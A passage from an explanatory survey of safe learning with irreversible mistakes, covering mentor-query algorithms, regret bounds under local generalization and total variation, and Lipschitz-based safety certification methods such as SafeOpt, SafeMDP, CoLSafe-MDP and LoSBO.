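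For some policy classes, the agent needs no assumption about payoffs. Suppose the mentor operates above some cut-off and waits below it, and states are again uniform and independent. The agent asks only when a state lies between the highest state where it knows the mentor would wait and the lowest where it knows the mentor would operate. Everywhere else, it can infer what the mentor would do, so it never makes a mistake and is safe even if any mistake would be fatal. The chance that it asks at step t is at most 2/t, so it asks fewer than 30 times on average in a million steps.

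This method fails for intervals because a short interval can lie undetected between two states where the mentor took the same action, whereas a cut-off cannot. It also fails for cut-offs if an adversary chooses the states, because the adversary can place every new state inside the remaining gap and force the agent to ask the mentor each time.

### Counting how often the mentor changes action

With local generalization, an agent can learn cut-offs even when an adversary chooses the states. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for states that are single numbers. It requires a limit on the number of *segments* in the mentor's policy, rather than a finite Littlestone dimension. A segment is a stretch of states where the mentor keeps to one action. A policy with K segments has K − 1 switches between actions, so a cut-off has two segments and one switch.

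The algorithm sorts states into buckets, which are short intervals with a starting length of 1/g. The designer chooses g based on the length of the run.

1. If no bucket contains the state, it creates one.
2. If the bucket contains no earlier query, it asks the mentor and remembers the answer.
3. If the bucket contains a query and the agent has used the bucket fewer than T/g times, it takes the action that the mentor showed there.
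4. If the agent has already used the bucket T/g times, it splits the bucket in half and starts again with the half that contains the state.

After a split, only one half keeps the old demonstration, so the agent will ask for help the first time a state falls in the other half.

Splitting is necessary because small losses can accumulate. In a run of 100 million steps with one switch, L = 1 and g equal to one million, an adversary could send every state to the bucket that contains the switch, always on the side where the agent has not asked. The loss from each mistake is at most one in a million, because that is the length of the bucket. But over 100 million steps the losses could add up to 100, and the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

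With splitting, the agent uses that bucket for only 100 steps. The switch then lies in one of the two halves (or on the border between them, where it can cause no more mistakes). That half also lasts 100 steps, and a mistake there costs at most half as much. The next one costs at most a quarter as much, and so on. The total loss from the switch is therefore at most

100 × (1/1,000,000) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.0002.

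The same argument works in general. A mistake can happen only in a bucket that contains a switch, because otherwise the mentor takes the same action throughout the bucket. Each switch adds at most 2LT/g² to the loss, and Plaut and colleagues bound the total by 2LKT/g².

The agent asks at most once in each bucket, so the number of queries is at most the number of buckets. If the states span a distance D, at most Dg + 2 buckets have the starting length. Each split uses up T/g steps, so there are at most g splits, which create at most 2g more buckets. The total is at most (D + 4)g.

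Both goals are therefore achievable if g grows faster than √T but more slowly than T. The bounds below are for g = T^(3/4), a mentor with a single cut-off, L = 1, and states between 0 and 1.

| Steps in the run | Largest share of steps with a query | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 4% |
| 100,000,000 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.5% | 0.0004% |

The improvement is slow, but the bounds hold for any order of states, and the agent does not need to know L or K.

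The hidden interval suggests why g has to grow faster than √T. If the agent's queries are about 1/g apart, an interval of length 1/g can fit between two of them. About T/g uniform states then fall inside it, and the average loss from a mistake there is L/(4g), so the total loss is about LT/(4g²), which shrinks to zero only if g grows faster than √T. The upper bound has the same form, apart from the constant and the number of segments.

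The bucket algorithm does not contradict the impossibility theorem for unrestricted mentors, because the mentors in that theorem have more segments in longer runs. When K grows at least as fast as g, the bound 2LKT/g² is at least proportional to LT/g, which grows without limit if g is sublinear.

The result for cut-offs is more surprising because their Littlestone dimension is infinite. An adversary can still cause this agent to make mistakes by choosing states closer and closer to the cut-off, but local generalization ensures that mistakes there carry almost no risk. Plaut and colleagues conclude that some policy classes are learnable in their setting but not in the standard one, even though their agent never observes payoffs.

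The algorithm works only in one dimension, where a switch is a single point, so halving a bucket leaves the switch in only one half. In two or more dimensions, even a mentor with only one rule for changing action can switch along a long boundary that passes through many buckets at once. The 2024 paper leaves open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when an adversary chooses the states.

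## Does the assumption still suffice when actions decide which states come next?

Regret in the catastrophe model, the setting of the results so far, compares the agent with the mentor on the states the agent meets. When actions also decide which states come next, this comparison can hide a serious mistake. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table in *When to Ask for Help*. If the arm cannot reach the floor, every later action is useless, so the agent has zero regret from then on, like an agent in Hell.

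For Markov decision processes, Plaut and colleagues therefore compare two separate runs of T steps with the same distribution of starting states. The agent acts in one and the mentor in the other. Each step earns a reward r between 0 and 1, which the agent never observes. Write s₁, s₂, … for the agent's states and m₁, m₂, … for the mentor's. The regret is the expected value of

[r(m₁, π(m₁)) + … + r(m_T, π(m_T))] − [r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)].

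If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret is T − 1.

The goal is now sublinear regret, which was too weak a standard for the catastrophe model. It is stricter here because an agent can lose reward at every step after an early catastrophe. An agent with a 1% chance of entering Hell at the first step loses about 0.01T reward on average, which is linear in T. A catastrophe in the last few steps reduces reward very little, so sublinear regret alone would still allow late catastrophes. The proof also covers these, as explained below.

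### The assumption for transitions

Let P(s, a) be the probability distribution of the next state after action a in state s. Plaut and colleagues now assume that

‖P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s'))‖_TV ≤ L‖s − s'‖

for every pair of states s and s'. The left side is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of next states.

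Suppose a cut can leave a patient either stable or bleeding. The patient is stable with probability 0.97 after the mentor's cut and 0.94 after the cut borrowed from s'. The probabilities of bleeding also differ by 0.03, so the total variation distance between the two outcome distributions is 0.03. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If L is 0.2, the assumption holds here only if s and s' are at least 0.15 apart.

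This assumption constrains the dynamics of the environment. In the catastrophe model, the borrowed action only had to be about as safe as the mentor's. Here it has to lead to about the same states with about the same probabilities, even if other states would be equally good. The assumption covers every set of states that could be a trap, because the agent does not know which states are traps and a state may turn out to be one only many steps later. As before, it restricts only pairs of states in which the mentor acts differently.

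### Worse states and worse actions

Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts using an intermediate quantity, the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states. State-based regret is the mentor's reward in its own run minus this quantity, and action-based regret is this quantity minus the agent's reward. For the robot arm that loses its object early, nearly all the regret is state-based.

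Let R be an upper bound on the total payoff that the agent loses relative to the mentor over all steps in the catastrophe model. This bound must hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The state-based part then follows in four steps.

1. Let Δ_t be the total variation distance between the distributions of the mentor's state and the agent's state at step t. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in worse states costs the agent at most Δ_t at that step.
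2. Both runs start alike, so Δ₁ = 0. If the agent acted exactly like the mentor at some step, the distance could not grow there, because applying the same transition rule to two distributions never increases their total variation distance. Any growth comes from the agent's deviation at that step.
3. Pick any set of states X_i for each step i, and let the payoff be the probability that the next state lies in X_i. The new assumption guarantees local generalization for these payoffs, whichever sets one picks. The agent therefore loses at most R in total.
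4. This includes the sets for which the deviations matter most, so Δ_t is at most R at every step. Over T steps, the state-based regret is at most T × R.

Plaut and colleagues can choose the worst sets afterwards because the agent never observes payoffs.

The factor of T appears because a wrong action at the start can lower the reward at every later step. If R shrinks to zero as T grows, T × R grows more slowly than T, so subconstant regret in the catastrophe model becomes sublinear regret in the decision process.

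The fourth step also implies more about safety than the bound on reward does. For any set of trap states, the agent's chance of being in the set at any given timestep is at most R higher than the mentor's. This limit also applies at the last timestep, so the agent cannot evade it by delaying catastrophes until the end of the run.

### Why rewards may jump

One of the two ways to bound the action-based part is to assume local generalization for the rewards as well, as Plaut and colleagues do in Theorem 8. Rewards can then serve as payoffs, the action-based regret is at most R, and the total regret is at most (T + 1) × R.

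Theorem 9 replaces that assumption with a count of the actions that differ from the mentor's. Each one lowers the immediate reward by at most 1, so the action-based regret is at most the expected number of such actions, which only needs to be sublinear. The rewards can change arbitrarily sharply, because occasionally losing one unit does no lasting damage. But a wrong transition can lose up to T units of reward, so local generalization is still necessary to make each one unlikely to matter.

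Theorem 10 combines these bounds for an algorithm that Plaut and colleagues also use in the catastrophe model. The agent queries the mentor at randomly scheduled steps, and a learning rule uses the answers to propose an action in every state. The agent takes that action only if the mentor took the same one in an earlier query at most a small distance ε away. Otherwise it asks for help. If states have n dimensions and are σ-smooth, and the policy class has VC dimension d, the regret is at most a constant times

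L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ).

A second version requires a finite Littlestone dimension and no smoothness.

With n = 1 and 100 million steps, Plaut and colleagues schedule queries at 1% of the steps and set ε to 0.0001. If L is 1, and ignoring the constant and the bracket, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake changes the probability of any set of next states by at most Lε = 0.0001, so R is about 0.01. The state-based regret is at most a million and the action-based regret at most 100, out of a possible reward of 100 million, so the average loss is at most about 1% of the maximum reward. Restoring the bracket makes the bound at least 18 times larger, even for d = 1.

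The result gets much weaker as the number of dimensions, n, grows. With n = 10, the same simplified calculation shows the loss reaching 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces in which every error is recoverable. The slow rate therefore seems to come from the size of the state space, not from irreversibility.

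### What happens in a deterministic world

The total variation condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. The consequences below follow from the formula and are not results in the paper.

In a deterministic world, each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state. If two actions lead to different next states, the total variation distance between their outcomes is 1, however close those states are. The condition can then hold only if s and s' are at least 1/L apart. So wherever the mentor switches between two actions, both must lead to exactly the same next state, and this must hold up to a distance of 1/L on either side of the switch.

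The car approaching a cliff at 20 metres per second shows how demanding this is. The cautious mentor starts to brake 100 metres from the edge, where driving on would be just as safe, and L = 0.02 per metre was enough for the catastrophe payoffs. But if the car drives on, it is 80 metres from the edge one second later. If it brakes steadily instead, it is between 83.2 and 83.3 metres from the edge, depending on the grip of the tyres. These outcomes do not overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1 right at the switch, and no L works. Braking earlier, the remedy in the catastrophe model, does not help here.

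Recording positions only to the nearest centimetre would make the assumption true with L = 1 per centimetre, but only in the trivial sense described earlier, where the agent can't apply what it learns in one state to any other.

The difficulty is a general property of total variation, which *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes as a distance between distributions that treats all distinct outcomes as equally far apart. Suppose a system halves a positive number at every step. The number approaches 0, but its total variation distance from 0 stays at 1. *Markov Chain Convergence in Kernel-Induced Geometry* (2026) analyses maps of this kind and finds that convergence fails in total variation but holds under a measure that accounts for how close the points are. The assumption in the Berkeley paper uses the distance between current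 states but ignores the distance between next states.

### Would noise help?

Noise can help if the two actions have the same effect at the switch. Suppose a nurse resets any drip that runs faster than 5 millilitres per minute to exactly 5 and leaves slower drips alone. At 5.01, resetting the drip gives 5 and leaving it alone gives 5.01. The difference is medically irrelevant, but in a deterministic world the total variation distance between the two outcomes is 1. It stays 1 however slightly the rate exceeds 5, so no L works.

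Suppose the rate after either action also varies randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two distributions at 5.01 overlap almost completely, with a total variation distance of about 0.04, so the condition holds with L of about 4 per millilitre per minute. If the standard deviation is only 0.01, L has to be about 40, so the guarantee is weaker when the drip is more precise.

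*Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) states the general principle that if the next state is a continuous function of the current state and action plus noise with a continuous density, the transition probabilities are continuous in total variation. Each action's outcomes then change gradually as the state changes, but two different actions can still have different outcomes at the point where the mentor switches between them. For the car at 100 metres, the total variation distance between the two actions' next-position distributions is about 0.9 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and still 0.13 when it is 10 metres. Neither distance is zero, so the condition still fails for every L.

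The VC version of Theorem 10 already requires some randomness. Under σ-smoothness, deterministic transitions can lead to at most 1/σ states, because each state they reach must have probability at least σ under the baseline distribution. But smoothness only requires each action's outcomes to be spread out, so two actions can still lead to separate regions, with a total variation distance of 1 between their next-state distributions.

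### Would a distance between outcomes help?

A natural alternative is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If both outcomes are certain, it equals the distance between the two next states, as the course notes *Lipschitz MDPs* explain. For the drip, the next states are 0.01 apart at 5.01, so L = 1 is enough without any noise. For the car, they are more than 3 metres apart at the switch, so the condition fails again.

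| Example | Total variation, no added noise | Total variation, with added noise | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drip, where both actions agree at the switch | fails | holds | holds |
| Car, where both actions are safe but lead to different positions | fails | fails | fails |

The same problem arises in control theory. *Ambiguity Tube MPC* (2022) proves that the distribution of the next state is Lipschitz continuous in the controller under the Wasserstein distance, and gives an example where this fails under total variation. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) notes that in a bounded space, the Wasserstein distance is at most the total variation distance times the diameter of the space. A Wasserstein version of local generalization would therefore be a weaker assumption in bounded spaces, apart from a change in L.

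However, the proof would not carry over unchanged. Its second step works because following the mentor's policy cannot increase the total variation distance, but following that policy can move two nearby states farther apart. If their distance grew by 10% per step, a gap of 1 millimetre would exceed 10 centimetres after 49 steps. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar effect for learned models of an environment. A model's accuracy over many steps depends on both its accuracy over one step and how much it can stretch distances. The first step of the proof would also need smooth rewards, because two states a centimetre apart can lie on opposite sides of the cliff's edge.

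The car example calls for a measure that ignores harmless differences. One candidate is the expected total reward from the current step to the end of the run if the agent takes a given action now and the mentor takes over afterwards. By a standard identity in reinforcement learning, regret equals the sum, over all steps, of how much worse the agent's action is than the mentor's by this measure. If the measure, divided by T to keep it between 0 and 1, satisfied local generalization, it could serve as the payoff, and regret would again be at most T × R, with no condition on total variation. The cautious driver would qualify under this measure if the reward were 1 for every second in which the car is intact, since the mentor can stop the car from 80 metres as well as from 83.

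Checking this alternative would require knowledge of the distant future, and it would protect only the chosen reward, while total variation limits the agent's added chance of entering any set of states. Plaut and colleagues note that earlier ways of splitting regret use long-term values of this kind, while their own uses only immediate rewards. They do not consider either approach better in general.

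### How well the agent performs

Under these assumptions, any shortfall in the agent's average reward relative to the mentor's tends to zero as T grows. The share of steps with a query also tends to zero, provided that the region the agent visits does not expand too fast. This condition is needed because the bound on queries grows with the expected nth power of the region's diameter.

Plaut and colleagues' proof limits how much the agent can outperform the mentor, and it does not show that the agent ever does. Total variation is symmetric, so the agent's states can be better or worse than the mentor's by at most R per step. The agent also rarely acts differently from the mentor, and each deviation can gain at most 1. Its average reward therefore converges to the mentor's, whether from above or below. If the mentor always chooses a safe but mediocre path, the agent will learn to do the same.

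Kosoy's result is stronger in this respect, because the agent approaches the reward of the *optimal* policy, provided that its advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as the effective length of a run. The number of queries grows with the fourth root of that length, whereas the bound on queries in the Berkeley result grows at least as fast as T^(3/4), even in one dimension.

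In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019) give the agent a different kind of help. It can specify a policy and request sample runs, called rollouts, to see where it leads. In a large class of decision processes with irreversible transitions, the number of rollout steps the agent needs grows only in proportion to log T, and its regret grows in proportion to √T. According to Plaut and colleagues, that bound also includes a parameter specific to the environment, while their own covers the worst case.

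Both earlier guarantees apply only when there are finitely many states. They therefore need no condition on how outcomes vary with distance, and their regret bounds don't contain the exponent that approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

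## How do methods based on Lipschitz continuity of risk certify unvisited states?

In all the results so far, the agent never observes how safe its actions are, but some agents can measure this. For example, a planetary rover can measure the slope of the ground it stands on, and its engineers know how steep a slope it can climb. Such an agent can use distance to judge safety without a mentor, because its measurements in one state give a bound on how dangerous nearby states can be.

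Let g(s) be the safety value of state s, for example the slope with a minus sign, and let h be the lowest value that counts as safe. The agent assumes that g is Lipschitz continuous, so it changes by at most L‖s − s'‖ between any two states. If measurements in s' show that g(s') is at least l, then

g(s) ≥ g(s') − L‖s − s'‖ ≥ l − L‖s − s'‖.

Every state s with l − L‖s − s'‖ ≥ h is therefore safe, so the agent can certify it (declare it safe) without visiting it. These states lie within a radius of (l − h)/L around s'. If l is 0.6, h is 0 and L is 2, the radius is 0.3.

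### How the certified region grows and where it stops

The agent can now move to the edge of the certified region, take another measurement there and certify more states. Suppose each state is a number s and its true safety value is 0.6 − s, so states up to 0.6 are safe. The agent starts at 0, its measurements are exact, and it uses L = 2, twice the true rate of change.

| Agent measures at | Safety value | Radius | Certified up to |
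|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.525 |
| 0.525 | 0.075 | 0.0375 | 0.5625 |

Each measurement halves the agent's remaining distance to the true limit of 0.6, so the agent can get arbitrarily close to the limit but never passes it. With L = 4, it would cover only a quarter of the remaining distance each time and would reach 0.41 after four measurements.

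In practice, growth stops earlier. If noise keeps l 0.05 below the true value, the agent cannot get past 0.55. If the states lie on a grid with spacing 0.1, the agent needs l to be at least 0.2 to certify the next state. It stops at 0.5, where the safety value is only 0.1, although 0.6 is also safe.

The agent also can't cross a gap of unsafe states. If the states from 1.0 onwards were safe again, it would never find out, because any radius that reached them would include the unsafe states in between, and a correct L rules that out.

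### From device settings to a Mars rover

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, uses this rule for tuning problems. One example is searching for the treatment settings that a patient finds most comfortable, without ever trying a setting below a minimum level of comfort. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm, which relies on a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts the value of every setting from the measurements so far, with an uncertainty range for each prediction. The lower end of that range serves as l. Each round has three steps.

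1. The algorithm certifies every setting that is close enough to an already certified one, by the rule above.
2. Among the certified settings, it selects those that could turn out to be the best, and those where a good measurement would allow it to certify more.
3. It tries the selected setting with the widest uncertainty range and updates the model.

A rover has to drive through intermediate states to reach a new one, whereas a device can switch directly between any two certified settings. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) extended the method to decision processes in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent enter a new state only if the state is certified and the agent can both reach it from the region it already trusts and return to that region through certified states. They prove that, with a probability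 the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state. They also prove that after a finite number of measurements the agent has explored everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

SafeMDP was tested in simulation on a real height map of Mars, covering 120 by 70 metres and divided into one-metre squares. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the slope limit was set at 25°, or about 47 centimetres per metre. Driving downhill is allowed, so the rover can enter a crater that it cannot leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds and stayed out of the crater. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored the slope limit drove across the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe climb.

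The comparison shows that an agent needs both the safety threshold and the way back. It is weaker evidence for certification by distance, because in these experiments Turchetta and colleagues took the certified region directly from the Gaussian process and used L only to choose where to measure. They also fixed the width of the uncertainty range at a less cautious value than their theorem requires, and tuned the model because the one-metre grid was too coarse for more cautious settings.

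### A faster version

The time needed to compute a Gaussian process estimate grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSafe-MDP, the algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026), instead estimates a state's safety value with a weighted average of all measurements taken within a fixed distance λ of that state. A new measurement changes only a few running totals for the states within that distance, so the time per update stays constant however long the agent has been running.

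Their guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent knows which state each action leads to.
- In each state it visits, the agent gets a noisy measurement of both the reward and the safety value, and it knows a bound on the noise.
- Reward and safety are Lipschitz continuous, and the agent knows L.
- The agent starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe.

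As in SafeMDP, the agent enters a state only if it can return. The designer chooses δ, and under these assumptions the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state is at most δ, however long the run lasts.

The estimate of a state's safety value can be wrong for two reasons. Measurements are noisy, though the effect of noise shrinks as they accumulate. They may also come from up to λ away, where the true value can differ by up to Lλ, and more data from the same distance do not reduce this error. In their first experiment, Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05 on a grid of 400 states. By their formula, the possible error is then about 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08. The agent therefore cannot extend the region from a state whose estimated safety is less than 0.08 above the threshold, unless the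 state's lower bound came from somewhere else.

Murali and colleagues also prove that exploration ends after finitely many moves, and that the agent's policy is then nearly the best one within the certified region. The bounds are loose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent explores until the possible error is 0.10, and no two certified states are more than 38 moves apart, the distance between opposite corners of the grid. The exploration phase could then take almost 1.5 million moves. With their discount factor of 0.99, total reward is at most 100, and the policy could fall short of the best one by 20. They expect faster progress in practice, because each measurement also gives information about neighbouring states.

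In the first experiment, rewards and safety values were random. CoLSafe-MDP's computing time stayed almost flat as the number of rounds rose from 50 to 300, while computing time grew steeply for SNO-MDP, a 2020 method that uses Gaussian processes. Neither method entered an unsafe state, and both found similar rewards. CoLSafe-MDP needed more rounds, but each round took much less time.

The second experiment used a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, with slopes above 29° counted as unsafe.

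| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the second phase, which uses the reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The number of certified states cannot be right, because a 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 states and, according to the paper, a sixth of them are unsafe. Even with a corrected number, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because SNO-MDP ran with a rule that stops expanding the region early once the best policy leads back inside it. The difference in speed doesn't depend on that count.

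Murali and colleagues give no reason for choosing L = 0.08, and they used the same value for Mars as for the random grids. If neighbouring squares are one unit apart, this value means that level ground takes at least seven squares to steepen to 29°, which is a strong assumption about a landscape with craters. The absence of violations is encouraging, but the theorem applies only if the assumption is true.

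### What happens if L is too small

Suppose the agent in the worked case uses L = 2, but the true L is 4. It measures a safety value of 0.6 and certifies every state within 0.3, but only the states within 0.15 are guaranteed to be safe. At a distance of 0.3, the safety value could be as low as 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6. The share of the certified region without a valid proof of safety is half on a line, three quarters in two dimensions, and 99.9% in ten dimensions.

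If the agent goes straight to the edge, it may learn about the mistake only by entering an unsafe state. If it happens to stop at 0.1 and measures 0.2 there, the value has dropped by 0.4 over a distance of 0.1, so L must be at least 4. Measurements can therefore show that L is too small but never that it is large enough, because the safety value may fall more steeply just beyond the last measurement.

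Under local generalization, a larger L than expected weakens the bound on regret but doesn't change what the agent does.

### Can anyone know the constant?

Fiedler and colleagues, the best-known critics of SafeOpt's assumptions, focus on a constant other than the Lipschitz constant. To compute a valid uncertainty range, SafeOpt needs an upper limit on the *norm* of the unknown function, which measures roughly how irregular the function is by the standards of the chosen Gaussian process. They review the known ways of expressing this norm and find none that lets engineers derive a usable limit from what they know. As far as they know, every implementation has therefore replaced the correct range with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations, which voids the guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently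 ensure that algorithms relying on this limit for safety are safe in practice.

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function.

| Version | Runs with a violation, on average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
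| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

A limit that is too low makes the algorithm unsafe, and one that is too high often stops it from exploring at all. The alternative, LoSBO, still uses a Gaussian process to choose what to try next, but it certifies settings using only the measured value, a known limit on the noise and a known L. If the limit on the noise is 0.05 and the agent measures 0.65, then l is 0.6, and the radius in the worked case is again 0.3. The guarantee then holds with certainty and does not depend on the Gaussian process.

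Fiedler and colleagues thus keep the assumption that L is known. They argue that L has a clear practical meaning, the fastest rate at which a quantity can change, and that control engineers have long worked with such limits. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that L and the limit on the noise are also unknown, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Murali and colleagues, however, consider L more intuitive to estimate from data than the norm.

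LoSBO had no safety violations in an experiment where Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test functions themselves and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown function. With a valid L, the absence of violations follows from their proof, so the experiment tests how well LoSBO explores but not what happens when L is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that an agent can't simply estimate L first, because the measurements needed to estimate it already have to be safe.

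An example from Tokmak and colleagues makes this problem look worse. Suppose a controller multiplies a deviation by a factor a at every step. With a = 0.9999, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. The outcome changes most sharply around the point where the system becomes unstable, and an agent that has measured only safe settings has little data on this change. An L estimated from its measurements is therefore likely to be too small near that point, where the agent most needs L to be large enough.

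Tokmak and colleagues prefer to estimate the norm while the algorithm runs, as *PACSBO* (2024) had proposed, so that the designer doesn't have to guess it. They generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and use a value near the top of the range of those functions' norms as the limit. In a test with 200 functions of known norm, the estimate was too low for only two. But the proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, and they acknowledge that nobody has access to that distribution in practice.

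The dispute probably has no general answer. An engineer can calculate L for a tank of water from the power of the heater, which limits how fast the water can heat up, but nobody has a similar calculation for how quickly the risk of an operation changes from one patient to the next.

### What each approach needs

Certification requires four things that local generalization does not.

These methods require safety values that the agent can observe. A rover can measure a slope before the slope damages it, but a surgeon cannot measure the risk of a cut in this way, so there is no l from which to calculate a radius.

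**A known L.** The radius depends on it directly.

Lipschitz-based methods need an initial safe set, because they certify new states by extending it. An agent with a mentor can start anywhere, because it can ask for help in its first state.

In SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP, the agent never enters a new state from which it cannot return. To check this, both algorithms need to know in advance where each action leads. The rule keeps the rover out of the crater, but it also rules out good actions that are irreversible. A surgical robot could never make the first cut, since no later action restores the patient to the earlier state. An agent with a mentor can make the cut because the mentor would make it.

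Certification needs no mentor and makes no assumption about anyone's policy, whereas the agent that Plaut and colleagues study needs a safe mentor to query and a known, sufficiently simple policy class. Certification can also lead to better behaviour than any available teacher's, because the agent looks for the best policy in the certified region, while the reward of an agent that learns from a mentor approaches the mentor's.

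### When the agent can neither ask nor certify

Some agents have no mentor and cannot be sure that an action is safe before they try it. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes field without at least partial supervision. He expects commercial pressure to lead to such deployments anyway, so he also studies how agents can be cautious without outside help.

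Liaw and Plaut (2025) analyse a simple case in *Learning When Not to Learn*. At each step, the agent observes a state and either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. An insurer deciding whether to accept an application faces this kind of choice. Declining costs nothing and accepting earns at most the premium, but one claim can be ruinous. The insurer learns how an application turns out only if it accepts.

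The expected reward for committing is Lipschitz continuous in the state, and the agent knows the Lipschitz constant L and a bound on the noise. The origin represents a completely familiar state, so distance from it measures how far a state is out-of-distribution. The reward is positive at the origin. States are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution, so the agent's actions don't influence later states. This assumption is much stricter than σ-smoothness, which lets the distribution change from step to step.

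The algorithm works as follows in a run of T steps with n-dimensional states.

1. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and divides the space into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If a state lies in a cube that doesn't touch the ball, the agent abstains.
3. In every other cube, the agent commits, records the reward and updates the cube's average.
4. Once the data show that committing is harmful throughout a cube, the agent always abstains there.

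In a run of a million steps with n = 1, the radius is about 13.8 and each cube is an interval of length 0.01. If L is 1, a commitment inside the ball has an expected loss of at most 13.8, and the run is long enough for the agent to recover that loss.

SafeOpt avoids a setting until it has proved the setting safe, while this agent keeps committing in the trusted region until it has proved that committing is harmful. The agent therefore makes some harmful mistakes by design, and the Lipschitz constant L limits how large each one can be. This approach would not suit a rover at the edge of a crater, where a single mistake could destroy it.

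Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret, now measured against the better of the two actions at each step, is at most a constant times

(L + v) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × p(ln T),

where v is the bound on the noise variance and p(R) is the probability that a state lies at a distance of at least R from the origin. The last term covers the good opportunities that the agent misses because it always abstains in distant states. For any fixed distribution, p(ln T) tends to zero as T grows, so the regret is sublinear.

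Convergence can be very slow. With n = 1 and L + v = 1, and ignoring the constant, the first term is larger than T at a million steps, so the bound is vacuous. At 10¹² steps, the first term is about 8% of T. If p(R) falls only as 1/R, the last term adds almost another 4% of T.

The exponent (n+1)/(n+2) is typical of problems where rewards are Lipschitz continuous and bounded, so the unlimited losses don't explain the slow learning. Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 result also relies on smoothness, but in a setting where errors are recoverable. An assumption about similar states lets the agent avoid learning about each state separately, and the agent loses only some reward if it infers wrongly.

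Two further theorems show that regret depends heavily on the agent's caution and on the states it meets. If the average distance from the origin is infinite, any algorithm that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret for some reward function. The proof uses the reward 1 − L‖s‖, which falls steadily with distance. But caution cannot help if every state is far away. Suppose L is 1, a run lasts 1,000 steps and all states lie at a distance of 1,000. Committing always earns 1 in one world and 1 − 1,000 = −999 in another. A single attempt loses 999 in the bad world, and never trying loses 1,000 in the good one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the agent loses about 500 on average whether it tries or not. As in Heaven or Hell, one answer from a mentor could tell the agent which world it is in.

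The model assumes that abstaining is harmless, which is false for a surgeon in the middle of an operation or a car at full speed. Liaw and Plaut also note that the model's catastrophes are irreparable only relative to the length of the run, because an agent can make up for any finite loss if it continues for long enough. This differs from a trap, which the agent can never escape.

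## Which assumptions do without a distance between states?

Local generalization and Lipschitz continuity both use a distance between states to transfer knowledge from one state to another. People often generalize without using such a distance. A surgeon who finds an artery where she usually cuts knows what will happen if she severs it, even if none of her earlier patients looked like this one, because she knows in general how bodies work. Researchers have studied several assumptions that give an agent this kind of general knowledge.

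### A prior that contains the true world

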